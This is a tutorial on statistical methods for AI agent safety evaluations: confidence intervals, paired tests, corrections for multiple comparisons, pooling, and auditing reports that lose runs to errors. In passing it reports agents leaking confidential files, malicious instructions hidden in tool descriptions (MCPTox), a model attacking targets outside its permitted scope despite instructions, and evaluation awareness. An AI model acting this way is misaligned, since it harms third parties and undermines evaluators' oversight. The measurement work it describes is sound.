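An interval that accounts for fixed categories can become narrower as one category gets worse. With six categories of 20 independent runs each, an unsafe rate of 25% in every category gives the average a standard error of 4.0 points. If the rate is instead 10% in five categories and 100% in the sixth, the average is still 25%, but its standard error is only 2.5 points. The sixth category adds nothing to the variance because the agent always fails there.

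In *ClawsBench*, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, running in Google's harness with written instructions for the tools, was unsafe in 33% or 48% of safety runs, depending on whether it also had a general safety prompt. On one file-sharing task, it gave out confidential contracts in all 10 runs across those two setups. A company couldn't tell from either average that it shouldn't let this agent share files.

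## Comparing models and categories

Readers of a results table usually want to know whether one model is safer than another, or whether one kind of harm is a bigger problem than the rest. Concluding that there is no difference when two intervals overlap, as many readers do, misses many real differences.

### Why overlap doesn't settle it

In the invented dataset, Model A was unsafe in 1 of 20 runs in category 2 and in 8 of 20 in category 4. The Wilson intervals, 0.9% to 23.6% and 21.9% to 61.3%, overlap slightly. Yet the 95% interval for the difference between the two rates is 9 to 57 percentage points, which excludes zero.

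Two intervals are separate only if the gap between the rates is larger than the sum of their margins of error. This is too strict a test for a difference, because the two rates are unlikely to be far off in opposite directions at once. The standard error of a difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), which is smaller than SE₁ + SE₂. If the two standard errors are equal, separate intervals require a gap of 3.9 standard errors, while a test at the 5% level requires only 2.8. Separate intervals are good evidence of a difference, but overlapping ones are inconclusive. Arawjo also warns against reading overlapping error bars by eye, and *evalstats* prints an interval for each difference instead.

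A simple method for two independent cells combines their Wilson intervals. Newcombe (1998), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions*, describes it and extends it to paired data. If the observed rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, with Wilson limits *l*₁ to *u*₁ and *l*₂ to *u*₂, the limits for the difference are

lower = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) − √((*p*₁ − *l*₁)² + (*u*₂ − *p*₂)²)

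upper = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) + √((*u*₁ − *p*₁)² + (*p*₂ − *l*₂)²)

In category 6, Model B's rate was 100% (12/12, interval 75.8% to 100%) and Model A's was 77.8% (14/18, interval 54.8% to 91.0%). The difference is 22.2 points, and the limits are

lower = 22.2 − √(24.2² + 13.2²) = −5.4

upper = 22.2 + √(0² + 23.0²) = 45.2

The scored runs are therefore compatible with Model B being anywhere from 5 points safer to 45 points less safe. Readers who put the formula in a spreadsheet can check it against an example in PSIAIMS's *Confidence Intervals for Independent Proportions in R*, where the interval for the difference between 36/154 and 12/77 is −3.6 to 17.5 points.

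These intervals treat repeated attempts at a task as independent. If the attempts have a correlation of 0.6, 20 runs provide only as much information as 12.5 independent ones, and the interval for the difference between categories 2 and 4 widens to 2 to 62 points. The difference also depends on how the evaluator wrote the tasks, so category 4 may be more dangerous for this agent or may just contain more effective traps.

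Overlap is an even worse test of whether two models are equally safe. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, treats two models as different if their intervals are separate and as equivalent if one interval lies entirely inside the other. Under the second rule, missing data can make a finding of equivalence more likely, since a model with fewer scored runs has a wider interval, which can more easily contain the other model's. In category 1, Model A's interval of 0% to 16.1% lies inside Model B's, which is 0% to 24.2%. But the interval for the difference runs from −16 to +24 points, so the data don't rule out a large gap. A better approach is to decide in advance how large a gap would matter, and to call the models equivalent only if the whole interval for the difference lies within that margin in either direction.

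### Pairing runs on the same tasks

If two models attempt the same tasks, some of the scatter affects both of them and cancels out. The variance of the difference is

variance of rate 1 + variance of rate 2 − 2 × covariance

The covariance is positive if the models tend to fail on the same tasks, which makes the interval narrower.

Suppose the developer of Model A adds a step in which the agent must confirm risky actions. An evaluator runs the old and new versions once each on the 60 tasks, with no errors:

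| | New version unsafe | New version safe |
|---|---|---|
| Old version unsafe | 6 | 9 |
| Old version safe | 1 | 44 |

The unsafe rate falls from 15/60 (25.0%) to 7/60 (11.7%), a drop of 13.3 points. The two versions had the same outcome on 50 tasks, which provide no evidence about which version is safer. McNemar's test therefore uses only the 10 discordant pairs, where one version was safe and the other unsafe. If the versions were equally safe, each discordant pair would be equally likely to favor either one. The observed split was 9 to 1, and the probability of a split at least that uneven is 22/1,024, so *p* = 0.021. A test that ignores the pairing gives *p* = 0.059.

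The exact test is somewhat conservative with so few pairs. The mid-*p* version counts only half the probability of the observed split, which gives a *p*-value of 0.012 here. Arawjo recommends the mid-*p* version for paired pass-or-fail results in small samples.

The intervals show the same gain:

| Method | 95% interval for the drop |
|---|---|
| Newcombe, ignoring the pairing | −0.7 to 26.9 points |
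| Newcombe, paired | 2.9 to 24.3 points |
| Bonett-Price, paired | 2.4 to 23.4 points |

Newcombe's paired method subtracts a term based on the correlation between the two versions' results. Newcombe calculated the coverage of ten paired methods at 9,100 combinations of settings, with 10 to 100 pairs each. The textbook Wald interval covered the true difference 85% of the time on average and almost never in the worst case. The best of the simpler methods, which is the one used in the table, averaged 97% coverage and never fell below 90%.

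Arawjo prefers the Bonett-Price interval, which is easier to compute by hand. It is the Wald interval for paired data, computed after adding one to each discordant count and two to the number of pairs. Bootstrap intervals fell short of 95% coverage on paired pass-or-fail data even with 100 items.

McNemar's test needs one outcome per model per task. If each model attempted each of 60 tasks twice, the evaluator should calculate each model's unsafe share on each task, take the difference between the models, and compute the interval from the 60 differences. Matching first attempts with first attempts and second with second would not give 120 independent pairs.

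### When one run of a pair ends in an error

A pair is complete only if both runs have a verdict, so an error in one model's run also removes the other model's valid run from the comparison. This second filter, applied after the one that drops error runs, can change both models' rates.

In category 6, Model A had 14 unsafe runs, four safe runs and two errors, and Model B had 12 unsafe runs and eight errors. Suppose the evaluator matched runs by task and attempt before seeing the results, and no pair had two errors. Ten complete pairs remain. Model B is unsafe in all 10, but Model A's rate depends on which of its runs were paired with Model B's errors:

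| Model A's four safe runs | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in complete pairs | 6/10 = 60% | 10/10 = 100% | 40 points |
| Two in complete pairs | 8/10 = 80% | 10/10 = 100% | 20 points |
| All paired with Model B's errors | 10/10 = 100% | 10/10 = 100% | 0 points |

When each model's results are filtered separately, the models' rates differ by 22 points in all three cases. The complete pairs compare both models on the same tasks, but those tasks may be unusual. In the last row, Model B's errors removed every attempt on which Model A behaved well from the complete pairs.

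Even the 40-point gap is weak evidence. It rests on four discordant pairs that all favour the same model, which gives *p* = 0.125 in the exact test. If nothing is known about the lost runs, the difference over all 20 scheduled pairs could be anywhere from 20 points in Model B's favour to 30 points against it.

More tasks are lost as more models are compared. If ten models each lose 5% of their runs independently, only about 60% of the tasks have a verdict for all ten. If a leaderboard used only those tasks, a crash in one model's sandbox could change another model's score. When comparing two models, an evaluator should publish the number of tasks with a verdict for both, each model's rate on those tasks, and each model's rate on all the tasks where it has a verdict. If the two comparisons disagree, the conclusion depends on the missing runs.

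### How many runs a comparison needs

Power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size. For two independent groups of equal size, a standard approximation for the number of runs per group is

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p̄* is the average of the two true rates. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level and the 0.84 from requiring 80% power.

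| True unsafe rates | Independent runs per group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 50% | 20 |
| 20% and 40% | 82 |
| 20% and 30% | 294 |
| 20% and 25% | 1,094 |

A cell of 20 runs is therefore enough to reliably detect only very large differences. If one model is truly unsafe 20% of the time and another 40%, the formula gives a 28% chance of detecting the difference with 20 runs each, so most such comparisons would show no significant difference.

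Observed differences that reach significance in cells this small tend to be larger than the true differences. With 20 runs per model and rates in this range, the observed gap usually has to be 25 to 30 percentage points to reach significance, so a true gap of 20 points can do so only if chance has made it look bigger.

Running both models on the same tasks can reduce the number of runs needed. If the models have different outcomes on 30% of tasks, detecting a difference between failure rates of 20% and 40% takes about 57 pairs instead of 82 runs per model. The reduction disappears if the models' failures are unrelated. The evaluator can use a pilot to estimate how often the outcomes differ. Errors will remove some pairs, so the plan should include extra tasks.

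### Testing many cells at once

If two models are equally safe in all six categories, a separate test at the 5% level in each category gives a false alarm more than 5% of the time overall. For independent tests, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95⁶ = 26.5%

Six categories allow 15 pairwise comparisons, and the number rises quickly. In Arawjo's example, eight models with five prompts each make 40 combinations and 780 comparisons. The gap between categories 2 and 4 above is one of 15 that a reader could have picked out after seeing the results, so its interval overstates the evidence.

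Bonferroni's correction multiplies every *p*-value by the number of tests. Holm's method multiplies the smallest *p*-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, and if an adjusted value is lower than the one before it, raises it to match. Both methods keep the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, and Holm's detects at least as many differences as Bonferroni's.

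False-discovery control has the looser aim of limiting the expected share of false alarms among the differences the evaluator reports. In the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the evaluator multiplies each *p*-value by the number of tests and divides the result by the *p*-value's rank, with the smallest ranked first. If a larger *p*-value ends up with a smaller adjusted value, the evaluator uses that adjusted value for the smaller *p*-value too.

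Models A and B don't differ significantly in any category, so these six *p*-values come from another invented comparison:

| Original | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| 0.009 | 0.054 | 0.045 | 0.027 |
| 0.020 | 0.120 | 0.080 | 0.040 |
| 0.030 | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.045 |
| 0.200 | 1.000 | 0.400 | 0.240 |
| 0.600 | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.600 |

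At the 5% level, one difference is significant with the Bonferroni correction, two with Holm and four with Benjamini-Hochberg. Holm is the better choice for a public claim that one model is more dangerous in a specific category, because a single false positive there does harm. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a search for categories that need more testing, because a false positive leads only to some extra runs. A non-significant result does not show that a category is safe in either case.

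When all the comparisons use the same tasks, the tests are correlated and these corrections can be stricter than necessary. Arawjo's simulations favoured Romano-Wolf, a method that uses resampling to account for the correlation, but only with at least 30 items.

*Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* includes a case in which the correction changed the conclusion. One of its benchmarks, MCPTox, hides malicious instructions in tool descriptions. The researchers compared tool names that indicated a threat with neutral names of similar length and form. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the threatening names lowered the attack success rate by 3.94 points (*p* = 0.014). The researchers added this comparison after seeing their first MCPTox results, but decided how to analyse it before running the matched neutral names. The comparison was one of five tests for that model,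 and Holm's method raised its *p*-value to 0.068, so the researchers called the evidence for Haiku inconclusive.

The published 95% interval for this effect, −7.22 to −0.82 points, excludes zero because the researchers corrected only the *p*-values, so a reader who looked at the interval alone would reach a different conclusion. The corrected *p*-value also depends on which tests count as one family. The researchers corrected each model's five tests separately, but treating all ten tests for the two models as one family would have raised the *p*-value to about 0.12. Researchers should fix the family before they see the results so that they can't choose the one that gives the answer they want.

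The same comparison for GPT-5-mini showed a drop of 2.46 points, with an interval that included zero. The two estimates differ by only 1.5 points, so these results don't establish that the names affect Haiku but not GPT-5-mini. Showing that the models respond differently would require an interval for that difference that excludes zero.

Leaderboards have the same problem on a larger scale. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a capability benchmark, gives agents 89 tasks in a computer terminal and at least five tries at each. An independent analysis of its public results resampled whole tasks and found that 24 of the 25 gaps between neighbouring ranks were too small to distinguish from chance. The agents ranked 5 to 13 all scored between 62% and 67%.

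Neighbours on the leaderboard are the hardest agents to separate. Across all 325 pairs of agents, the analysis could separate 77% with false-discovery control, so the leaderboard is still informative. The main limit was the number of tasks, because repeated tries at a task tended to agree. Treating all 52,104 tries as independent would have made the intervals about half as wide. Claude Opus 4.5's scores also spanned 15 points across four harnesses, so a gap between two entries may be weak evidence of which model is better, even when it is too large to be due to chance.

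### Partial pooling

When each cell in a table has few runs, the highest observed rate is often an overestimate. If an agent had a true unsafe rate of 25% in all six categories, with 20 independent runs in each, the highest observed rate would be about 38% on average. Partial pooling reduces this error by pulling each cell's estimate toward the overall rate, most strongly in cells with few runs.

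A simple version starts from a Beta(2, 6) prior, which has a mean of 25% and counts as much as eight earlier runs, two of them unsafe. The estimate for a cell with *k* unsafe runs out of *n* is

(*k* + 2) / (*n* + 8)

| Cell | Observed rate | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, category 1 | 0/20 = 0% | 2/28 = 7.1% |
| Model A, category 4 | 8/20 = 40.0% | 10/28 = 35.7% |
| Model A, category 6 | 14/18 = 77.8% | 16/26 = 61.5% |
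| Model B, category 1 | 0/12 = 0% | 2/20 = 10.0% |
| Model B, category 6 | 12/12 = 100% | 14/20 = 70.0% |

The pooled estimates for the clean cells are more sensible than 0%. Pooling moves the estimate for Model B's clean cell further from 0% than the estimate for Model A's, because Model B's cell has fewer scored runs.

The prior's weight of eight runs is arbitrary. A hierarchical model estimates from the data how much the categories differ, and pulls their rates together less if they differ a lot. Model A's rates range from 0% to 78%, a far wider spread than chance would produce. A rough calculation from the variance between its categories gives a prior worth only about 1.5 runs. That prior would move Category 6 from 78% to 74%, although an estimate of the spread from only six categories is uncertain.

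*HiBayES* does this at several levels at once. Attempts are grouped into tasks, tasks into categories, and categories into models. The method models the rates at each level as draws from a shared distribution and estimates that distribution's spread. The institute's free *HiBayES* software (UKGovernmentBEIS) is designed for *Inspect* logs.

Luettgau and colleagues tried the framework on the agent benchmark GAIA, with 165 tasks and about 10 attempts per task for each model. On most tasks, a model either passed every attempt or failed every one. A beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate, fitted these results better than an ordinary binomial model, and Luettgau and colleagues recommend it for agents.

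Luettgau and colleagues also say that a hierarchical model needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because it estimates all the rates together. Pooling reduces the risk of extreme estimates that arise by chance, but it doesn't guarantee a false alarm rate of 5% or less. They recommend the framework for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, but the true rates in their three examples are unknown, so the examples can't show how often the intervals contain the true rate in samples that small.

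The prior on the spread also has to be chosen carefully. In two of the examples, Luettgau and colleagues used a prior under which domains differ by only about 0.1 on the log-odds scale. With a centre of 25%, a spread of 0.1 would put 95% of categories between about 21% and 29%. Those examples had at least 257 items per benchmark, which was enough data to outweigh the prior. With 20 runs per category, the same prior could hide much of the difference between a safe category and a dangerous one.

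A serious objection to pooling in safety work is that an agent's good behaviour with email may be poor evidence of whether it will delete a customer's files, yet pooling uses the first to lower the estimate for the second. If a company refuses to deploy agents with an unsafe rate above 70% in any category, Model A fails on its observed rate of 78% but passes on its pooled estimate of 61.5%. Excluding error runs can make this problem worse. If Model B's eight lost runs in category 6 had all been unsafe, its estimate would be 22/28, or 79%, but without them it falls to 70%.

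Printing the raw counts beside the pooled estimate lets a careful reader spot the outlier, but it doesn't help if the deployment rule uses only the pooled number. For category 6, the table could show "14/18 unsafe, 55% to 91%; pooled estimate 61.5%", and the company should base its limit on the category's own count and interval. Pooled estimates are more useful for deciding which of many small cells to test again.

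## Writing the report and checking someone else's

A good results report gives enough counts for a reader to recompute every rate. For the invented dataset, that takes a results table, an aggregate line, an error table and a paragraph of text.

### The results table

Each row gives one cell's counts, its rate over scored runs with a Wilson interval, and its worst-case bounds.

| Cell | Scheduled | Unsafe | Safe | Error | Rate, scored runs | 95% interval | Worst-case bounds |
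|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, category 1 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0% | 0–16.1% | 0% |
| A, category 2 | 20 | 1 | 19 | 0 | 5.0% | 0.9–23.6% | 5% |
| A, category 3 | 20 | 5 | 14 | 1 | 26.3% | 11.8–48.8% | 25–30% |
| A, category 4 | 20 | 8 | 12 | 0 | 40.0% | 21.9–61.3% | 40% |
| A, category 5 | 20 | 2 | 17 | 1 | 10.5% | 2.9–31.4% | 10–15% |
| A, category 6 | 20 | 14 | 4 | 2 | 77.8% | 54.8–91.0% | 70–80% |
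| B, category 1 | 20 | 0 | 12 | 8 | 0% | 0–24.2% | 0–40% |
| B, category 2 | 20 | 0 | 18 | 2 | 0% | 0–17.6% | 0–10% |
| B, category 3 | 20 | 4 | 14 | 2 | 22.2% | 9.0–45.2% | 20–30% |
| B, category 4 | 20 | 6 | 12 | 2 | 33.3% | 16.3–56.3% | 30–40% |
| B, category 5 | 20 | 2 | 16 | 2 | 11.1% | 3.1–32.8% | 10–20% |
| B, category 6 | 20 | 12 | 0 | 8 | 100% | 75.8–100% | 60–100% |

The caption should state that these intervals treat the two attempts at each task as independent, which probably makes them too narrow.

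The aggregate line has to name its weights and its cluster unit:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe rate over scored runs, six categories weighted equally | 26.6% | 27.8% |
| 95% interval, clustered by task, categories fixed | 19% to 34% | Withheld |
| Worst-case bounds | 25.0% to 28.3% | 20.0% to 40.0% |
| Bounds with sampling error (plain Wilson) | 18% to 37% | 14% to 49% |

Model B's interval would mislead readers. If its repeated attempts agree about as often as Model A's, the same method gives roughly 21% to 34%. This is slightly narrower than Model A's interval, even though Model B lost six times as many runs, because the method assigns no sampling error to Model B's two cells at 0% and one cell at 100%.

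The error table shows what went wrong. These causes are invented too:

| Cause | Model A | Model B | Where Model B's errors fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader output unreadable | 1 | 14 | 6 in category 1, 8 in category 6 |
| Sandbox died | 1 | 6 | 2 in category 1, 4 in categories 2 to 5 |
| Model service timed out | 2 | 3 | Categories 2 to 5 |
| Log missing | 0 | 1 | Category 4 |
| Total | 4 | 24 | |

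Fourteen of Model B's 24 errors are grading failures, so a second grader could probably recover them from the saved records. The evaluator should try this before publishing anything. If it doesn't work, the results paragraph could read:

> We scheduled 120 runs per model, with two attempts at each of 10 tasks in each of six harm categories. Model A acted unsafely in 30 runs and safely in 86, and four runs ended without a verdict. Model B acted unsafely in 24 and safely in 72, and 24 ended without a verdict, mostly because we could not read the grader's output. With the categories weighted equally, the unsafe rate over scored runs was 26.6% for Model A (95% interval 19% to 34%, clustered by task) and 27.8% for Model B. If we count the runs without a verdict as all safe or all unsafe, the rate over all scheduled runs ranges from 25.0% to 28.3% for Model A and from 20.0% to 40.0% for Model B.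 We cannot say which model is safer. Both often acted unsafely in category 6, in at least 14 of 20 runs for Model A and at least 12 of 20 for Model B.

Some claims about the two models hold up and others don't:

| Claim | Supported? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model B is safer than Model A | No | Between 6 and 10 unsafe runs among Model B's 24 lost ones would produce a tie |
| The models are equally safe | No | The lost runs alone could put Model B anywhere from 8 points safer to 15 points less safe |
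| Model A is safe in category 1 | No | A true unsafe rate of 16% is compatible with 0/20 |
| Category 6 had the highest unsafe rate for both models | Yes, on these runs | It was at least 70% for Model A and 60% for Model B, and no other category could exceed 40% |
| Model B lost more runs than Model A | Yes | The counts are 24 and 4, though the fault may lie in the grader or sandbox |

### Very small cells

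When a table cell covers only four or six scored runs, a percentage suggests far more precision than the data support. Below some limit, such as 10 scored runs, a table should by default print only the count ("2/4", without the 50%), because this is the simplest option and loses no information. An evaluator can add an exact interval wherever a reader might take a clean result as proof of safety.

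Merging cells gives a larger sample, but the result can depend on which cells are merged. Model A's category 6 has 14 unsafe runs out of 18, or 78%. The rate falls to 37% (14/38) if category 6 is merged with category 1, and to 58% (22/38) if it is merged with category 4. An evaluator who chooses the merge after seeing the counts can make the most dangerous category look moderate. A merge is fair if the evaluator chose it beforehand because the harms are alike, and applies it to every model.

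Running more tests is the best option if the budget allows, provided the rule for adding runs doesn't favour one kind of result. Suppose an agent is unsafe in 10% of its runs. The evaluator runs each cell 20 times, accepts the result if at most one run was unsafe, and otherwise adds 20 runs and pools all 40. The published rate will average 8.7%, because cells that score low by chance keep their low rates, while the extra runs tend to pull high rates back towards 10%. Adding the same number of runs to every model's cell, whatever the first results were, avoids this bias.

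UK AISI has released *optstop*, an open-source tool that continues an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough. This is a sensible way to use a limited budget, but the final interval has to account for the stopping rule, because an ordinary Wilson interval assumes that the number of runs was fixed in advance.

### What to fix before the runs begin

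Before the first run, the evaluator should write down:

- the rules for classifying outcomes, retries and filter stops
- the main denominator and the weights for the aggregate
- the interval method and the cluster unit
- the limit below which a cell shows counts only, and any planned merges
- the comparisons to test and the correction for making several of them
- the share of errors at which the evaluation stops for repairs

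An easy way to do this is to write the whole report with the numbers left blank. A blank table quickly exposes undecided questions, such as what goes under "n" when a run crashes. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of ten members including the UK, the US, Korea and Singapore, recommends something similar. It describes preregistration as approving the experiments and draft reports of results before the evaluator starts setting up the model for testing.

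The evaluator also needs some tasks for debugging and adjusting the harness. NAAIMES advises keeping these separate from the tasks behind the published result. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. For a benchmark of 60 tasks in six categories, that would leave two or three tasks per category for the final evaluation. NAAIMES adds that the absolute size of the sets matters more than the percentages. A small safety benchmark would do better to tune on a handful of separately written tasks and keep nearly all the others for the result.

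### Five checks for a reader

A reader can make most of these checks with a calculator, starting with the ones that need the least information.

1. Add up the outcomes. Unsafe, safe and error runs should equal the number of runs in the plan, which is usually models × tasks × attempts. A shortfall means that some runs are missing from the table.
2. Compare the denominators across cells. In a cell of 20 runs, every rate is a multiple of 5%. A cell that shows 22.2% must have a different denominator, probably because the evaluator dropped two runs and divided 4 by 18.
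3. Compare the errors across models. If two models have the same number of scheduled runs, add the error runs of the safer-looking model to its unsafe runs. If the total is still below the other model's unsafe runs, no verdict on the lost runs could reverse the order. For Model B, 24 + 24 is 48, far above Model A's 30.
4. Look for zeros without an upper limit. The Wilson limit is 3.84/(*n* + 3.84), so a reader can supply it whenever the paper gives *n*.
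5. Check whether the interval treats repeats as independent. Compute the plain Wilson interval from the published counts. If it matches the published one and the runs include several attempts at each task, the evaluator has ignored the clustering.

News reports of one capability test show why the first two checks are useful. The UK institute ran OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network which it calls its hardest. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the institute as saying that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it "in every completed run". A reader can't tell from this how many runs were incomplete. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11 completed runs, after an infrastructure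 problem cut one other run short.

The lost run hardly matters here, since GPT-6 Astra's success rate over all 12 runs is at least 92% whether that run is counted as a success or a failure. A larger concern is that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the researchers intended, which no confidence interval accounts for.

### Recovering counts from percentages

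When a paper gives percentages without counts, a reader can often work backwards, because only certain fractions round to a given figure. The steps are:

1. List the denominators that the design could have produced.
2. Multiply each one by the published percentage and take the nearest whole number.
3. Divide that number by the denominator and check that the result rounds back to the published figure.
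4. If several cells should have the same denominator, keep only denominators that work for all of them.

In September 2026 the UK institute published a simulated cyber test in which agents could attack targets outside their permitted scope. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

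These figures fit 48 runs per model (14/48 is 29.17% and 3/48 is 6.25%) but not 50, because 14/50 is 28% and 15/50 is 30%. If both models had the same number of runs, the only run counts up to 200 that fit both percentages are 48, 96, 144 and 192. With 192 runs, there would be 56 and 12 attacks instead of 14 and 3.

Spreadsheets round 6.25 up to 6.3, but Python's standard formatting gives 6.2, so a reader who checks 3/48 with the wrong tool would reject a fraction that fits. The models may also have had different numbers of runs, for instance after errors. In that case, the smallest numbers of runs that fit would be 24 (7/24) and 16 (1/16).

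The percentages therefore suggest 48 runs per model but don't establish it, so any interval for them needs the institute's own run count. An interval based on 192 runs would be about half as wide as one based on 48, and the upper limit for GPT-5.5's zero would be just over a quarter as high.

### Auditing the Korean and Singaporean evaluation

Baek and colleagues print a numerator and denominator beside every percentage in their main results tables, which makes the reader's job much easier than in most papers. The tables account for all 720 scheduled runs but give no confidence intervals.

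The lost runs are all in one part of the evaluation. When Singapore ran the six scenarios that Korea had designed, 17 of 180 runs didn't finish within the limit, and the institutes excluded them. The paper's Models A, B and C are numbered 1, 2 and 3 below to keep them apart from the invented models. A run counts as unsafe if the agent failed at least one safety criterion that applied. The intervals and bounds are recomputed from the published counts:

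| Model | Scheduled | Excluded | Unsafe, scored runs | Plain Wilson interval | Worst-case bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 4 | 30/56 = 53.6% | 40.7–66.0% | 50.0–56.7% |
| 2 | 60 | 5 | 22/55 = 40.0% | 28.1–53.2% | 36.7–45.0% |
| 3 | 60 | 8 | 33/52 = 63.5% | 49.9–75.2% | 55.0–68.3% |

Model 2 had the lowest unsafe rate on these runs, however the excluded runs would have turned out, because its upper bound is below the lower bounds of the other two models. The order of Models 1 and 3 depends on the excluded runs.

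Each model's 60 runs are 10 repeats of six scenarios, so the Wilson intervals are too narrow for a claim about other scenarios like these. If repeats of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.6, the 60 runs give about as much information as nine independent runs. The repeats probably agree closely. In Singapore's runs of its own delivery-update scenario, for example, Models 1 and 3 never had a fully safe run.

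The tables also suggest that all 17 excluded runs came from one scenario. Each model should have 400 correctness criteria and 350 safety criteria across 60 runs of the Korean scenarios. Model 1's totals are 24 and 12 short, Model 2's are 30 and 15 short, and Model 3's are 48 and 24 short, which is exactly six correctness criteria and three safety criteria per excluded run. The scenario is most likely the flight-booking task, which had the longest runs, with a mean of up to 59 turns under a limit of 60 steps. If so, Model 3 had only two scored runs out of 10 on that task, and the task made up about 4% of its scored runs instead of the planned 17%.

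Korea's table lists no runs stopped by the limit, but its denominators vary too. The share of fully safe runs is calculated over 55, 51 and 50 runs, while the correctness figures include all 60. The missing runs are presumably those in which no safety criterion applied, because the agent never reached a step where it could leak anything. Model 2 was fully safe in 27 of 51 runs, or 52.9%, but the figure would be 45.0% over all 60 runs.

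Some of those Korean runs may also have hit the message limit without being recorded as doing so, because Korea's pipeline uses *Inspect*, which still scores runs that hit the limit. The longest Korean scenarios averaged up to 63 turns, and each turn that uses a tool adds at least two messages towards the limit of 150. If so, the two institutes treated these runs differently, which would make their rates harder to compare.

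Recomputing the percentages reveals one error that carries over into the text. For Singapore's runs of its own scenarios, the table lists Model 1 as meeting 80.0% of safety criteria, but the count beside it, 242/284, is 85.2%. The paper then gives the range across all models and pipelines as 80.0% to 100%. The true minimum is 80.2%, from a different model in the other pipeline. The error therefore barely changes the range, but it makes Model 1's reported result about five points too low.

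The unit also matters for the grader. People reviewed a 10% sample of runs, and for Singapore the grader agreed with them on 405 of 408 criteria (99.3%) but only 33 of 36 runs (91.7%). Agreement on runs is the relevant figure for a run-level unsafe rate, because one wrong criterion can change the verdict on a run. The Wilson interval for the share of runs with a disagreement has an upper limit of 22%.

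### Auditing a system card

In a system card, a developer describes a model's tests and risks. OpenAI's summary of the card for GPT-6 Astra reports a simulation using more than 54,000 tasks from Codex, the company's coding agent. Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

A ratio isn't enough to judge the evidence, because two flags against four could easily be chance, which is much less plausible for 200 against 400. Suppose Astra and Sol each ran 54,000 tasks, and Astra was flagged once in 40 of them and Sol once in 80. The rates would be 0.07% and 0.15%, and a split this uneven would be very unlikely if the models were equally prone to flags (*p* < 0.001).

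At rates this low, however, even a small share of error runs matters. The gap in this example is 40 flags, or 0.07% of the tasks. If 40 of Astra's runs had ended without a verdict, the worst-case bounds would allow Astra as many flagged runs as Sol. That extreme is implausible, but a reader can't assess it without the number of error runs for each model.

False alarms can also distort the ratio between two models. A grader that wrongly flags one safe run in 2,000 would produce about 27 false flags for each model. In the example, that would leave about 13 correct flags for Astra and 53 for Sol, a ratio of about one to four instead of one to two. To interpret the ratio, a reader needs to know how many of each model's flags human reviewers confirmed.

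*GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article from the software security company Socket, points out that OpenAI's launch announcement left out independent findings that count against this favourable comparison. The card describes evaluations in which Astra attempted simulated supply chain attacks on open-source maintainers, so a reader should check the card as well as the announcement.

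The UK institute's simulation ranked the two models in the opposite order, with Astra at 29.2% and Sol at 6.3%. Sampling error is unlikely to be the main reason. The tests used different tasks, and the UK test ran with the developer's cyber classifiers off. OpenAI also says that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to notice that it is being tested, limits how far its own results generalise. A system card reader should therefore compare test conditions before comparing intervals.

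### What official guidance asks for

NAAIMES asks evaluators to report standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals. It also tells them to keep full logs of the agent and the grader, record the versions and settings, start with small runs and check automated grading against human judgements. These are good rules for agent safety tests, though the document is mainly about automated capability tests. Agent evaluations, safeguard tests and propensity evaluations (tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way) are outside its scope, but it notes that many of its practices apply to agents.

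For agents, it refers readers to other documents, including NIST AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmarks for both language models and agent systems. NIST announced the initial public draft on 30 January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, with comments open until 31 March. The draft's three parts cover choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. Its practices are voluntary and preliminary, so a report that follows them should name the version.

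*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which mainly covers whether a task tests the intended ability and whether the grader recognises success. One fault Zhu and colleagues found was that TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, counted empty responses as successes. The equivalent fault in a safety benchmark is recording a crashed run as safe.

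The network's guidance recommends software that handles errors and tells evaluators to document any problems and consider rerunning the affected parts, but it doesn't say whether runs lost to errors stay in the denominator, how to report their number, or when a rerun may replace the original. An evaluator could therefore follow all its advice on uncertainty and logs and still publish Model B's pooled result as "25.0%, 95% interval 17.4% to 34.5%", without mentioning the 24 lost runs. Requiring reports to give the scheduled, unsafe, safe and error counts for every cell would fix most of this.

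Even basic reporting of uncertainty is uncommon. Arawjo writes that only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers report any statistics. The figure appears to come from *Measuring What Matters* (2025), in which Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. Their 16% is the share that used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, which is narrower than reporting "any statistics". The review covered language-model benchmarks in general, so the share among agent safety benchmarks may differ.
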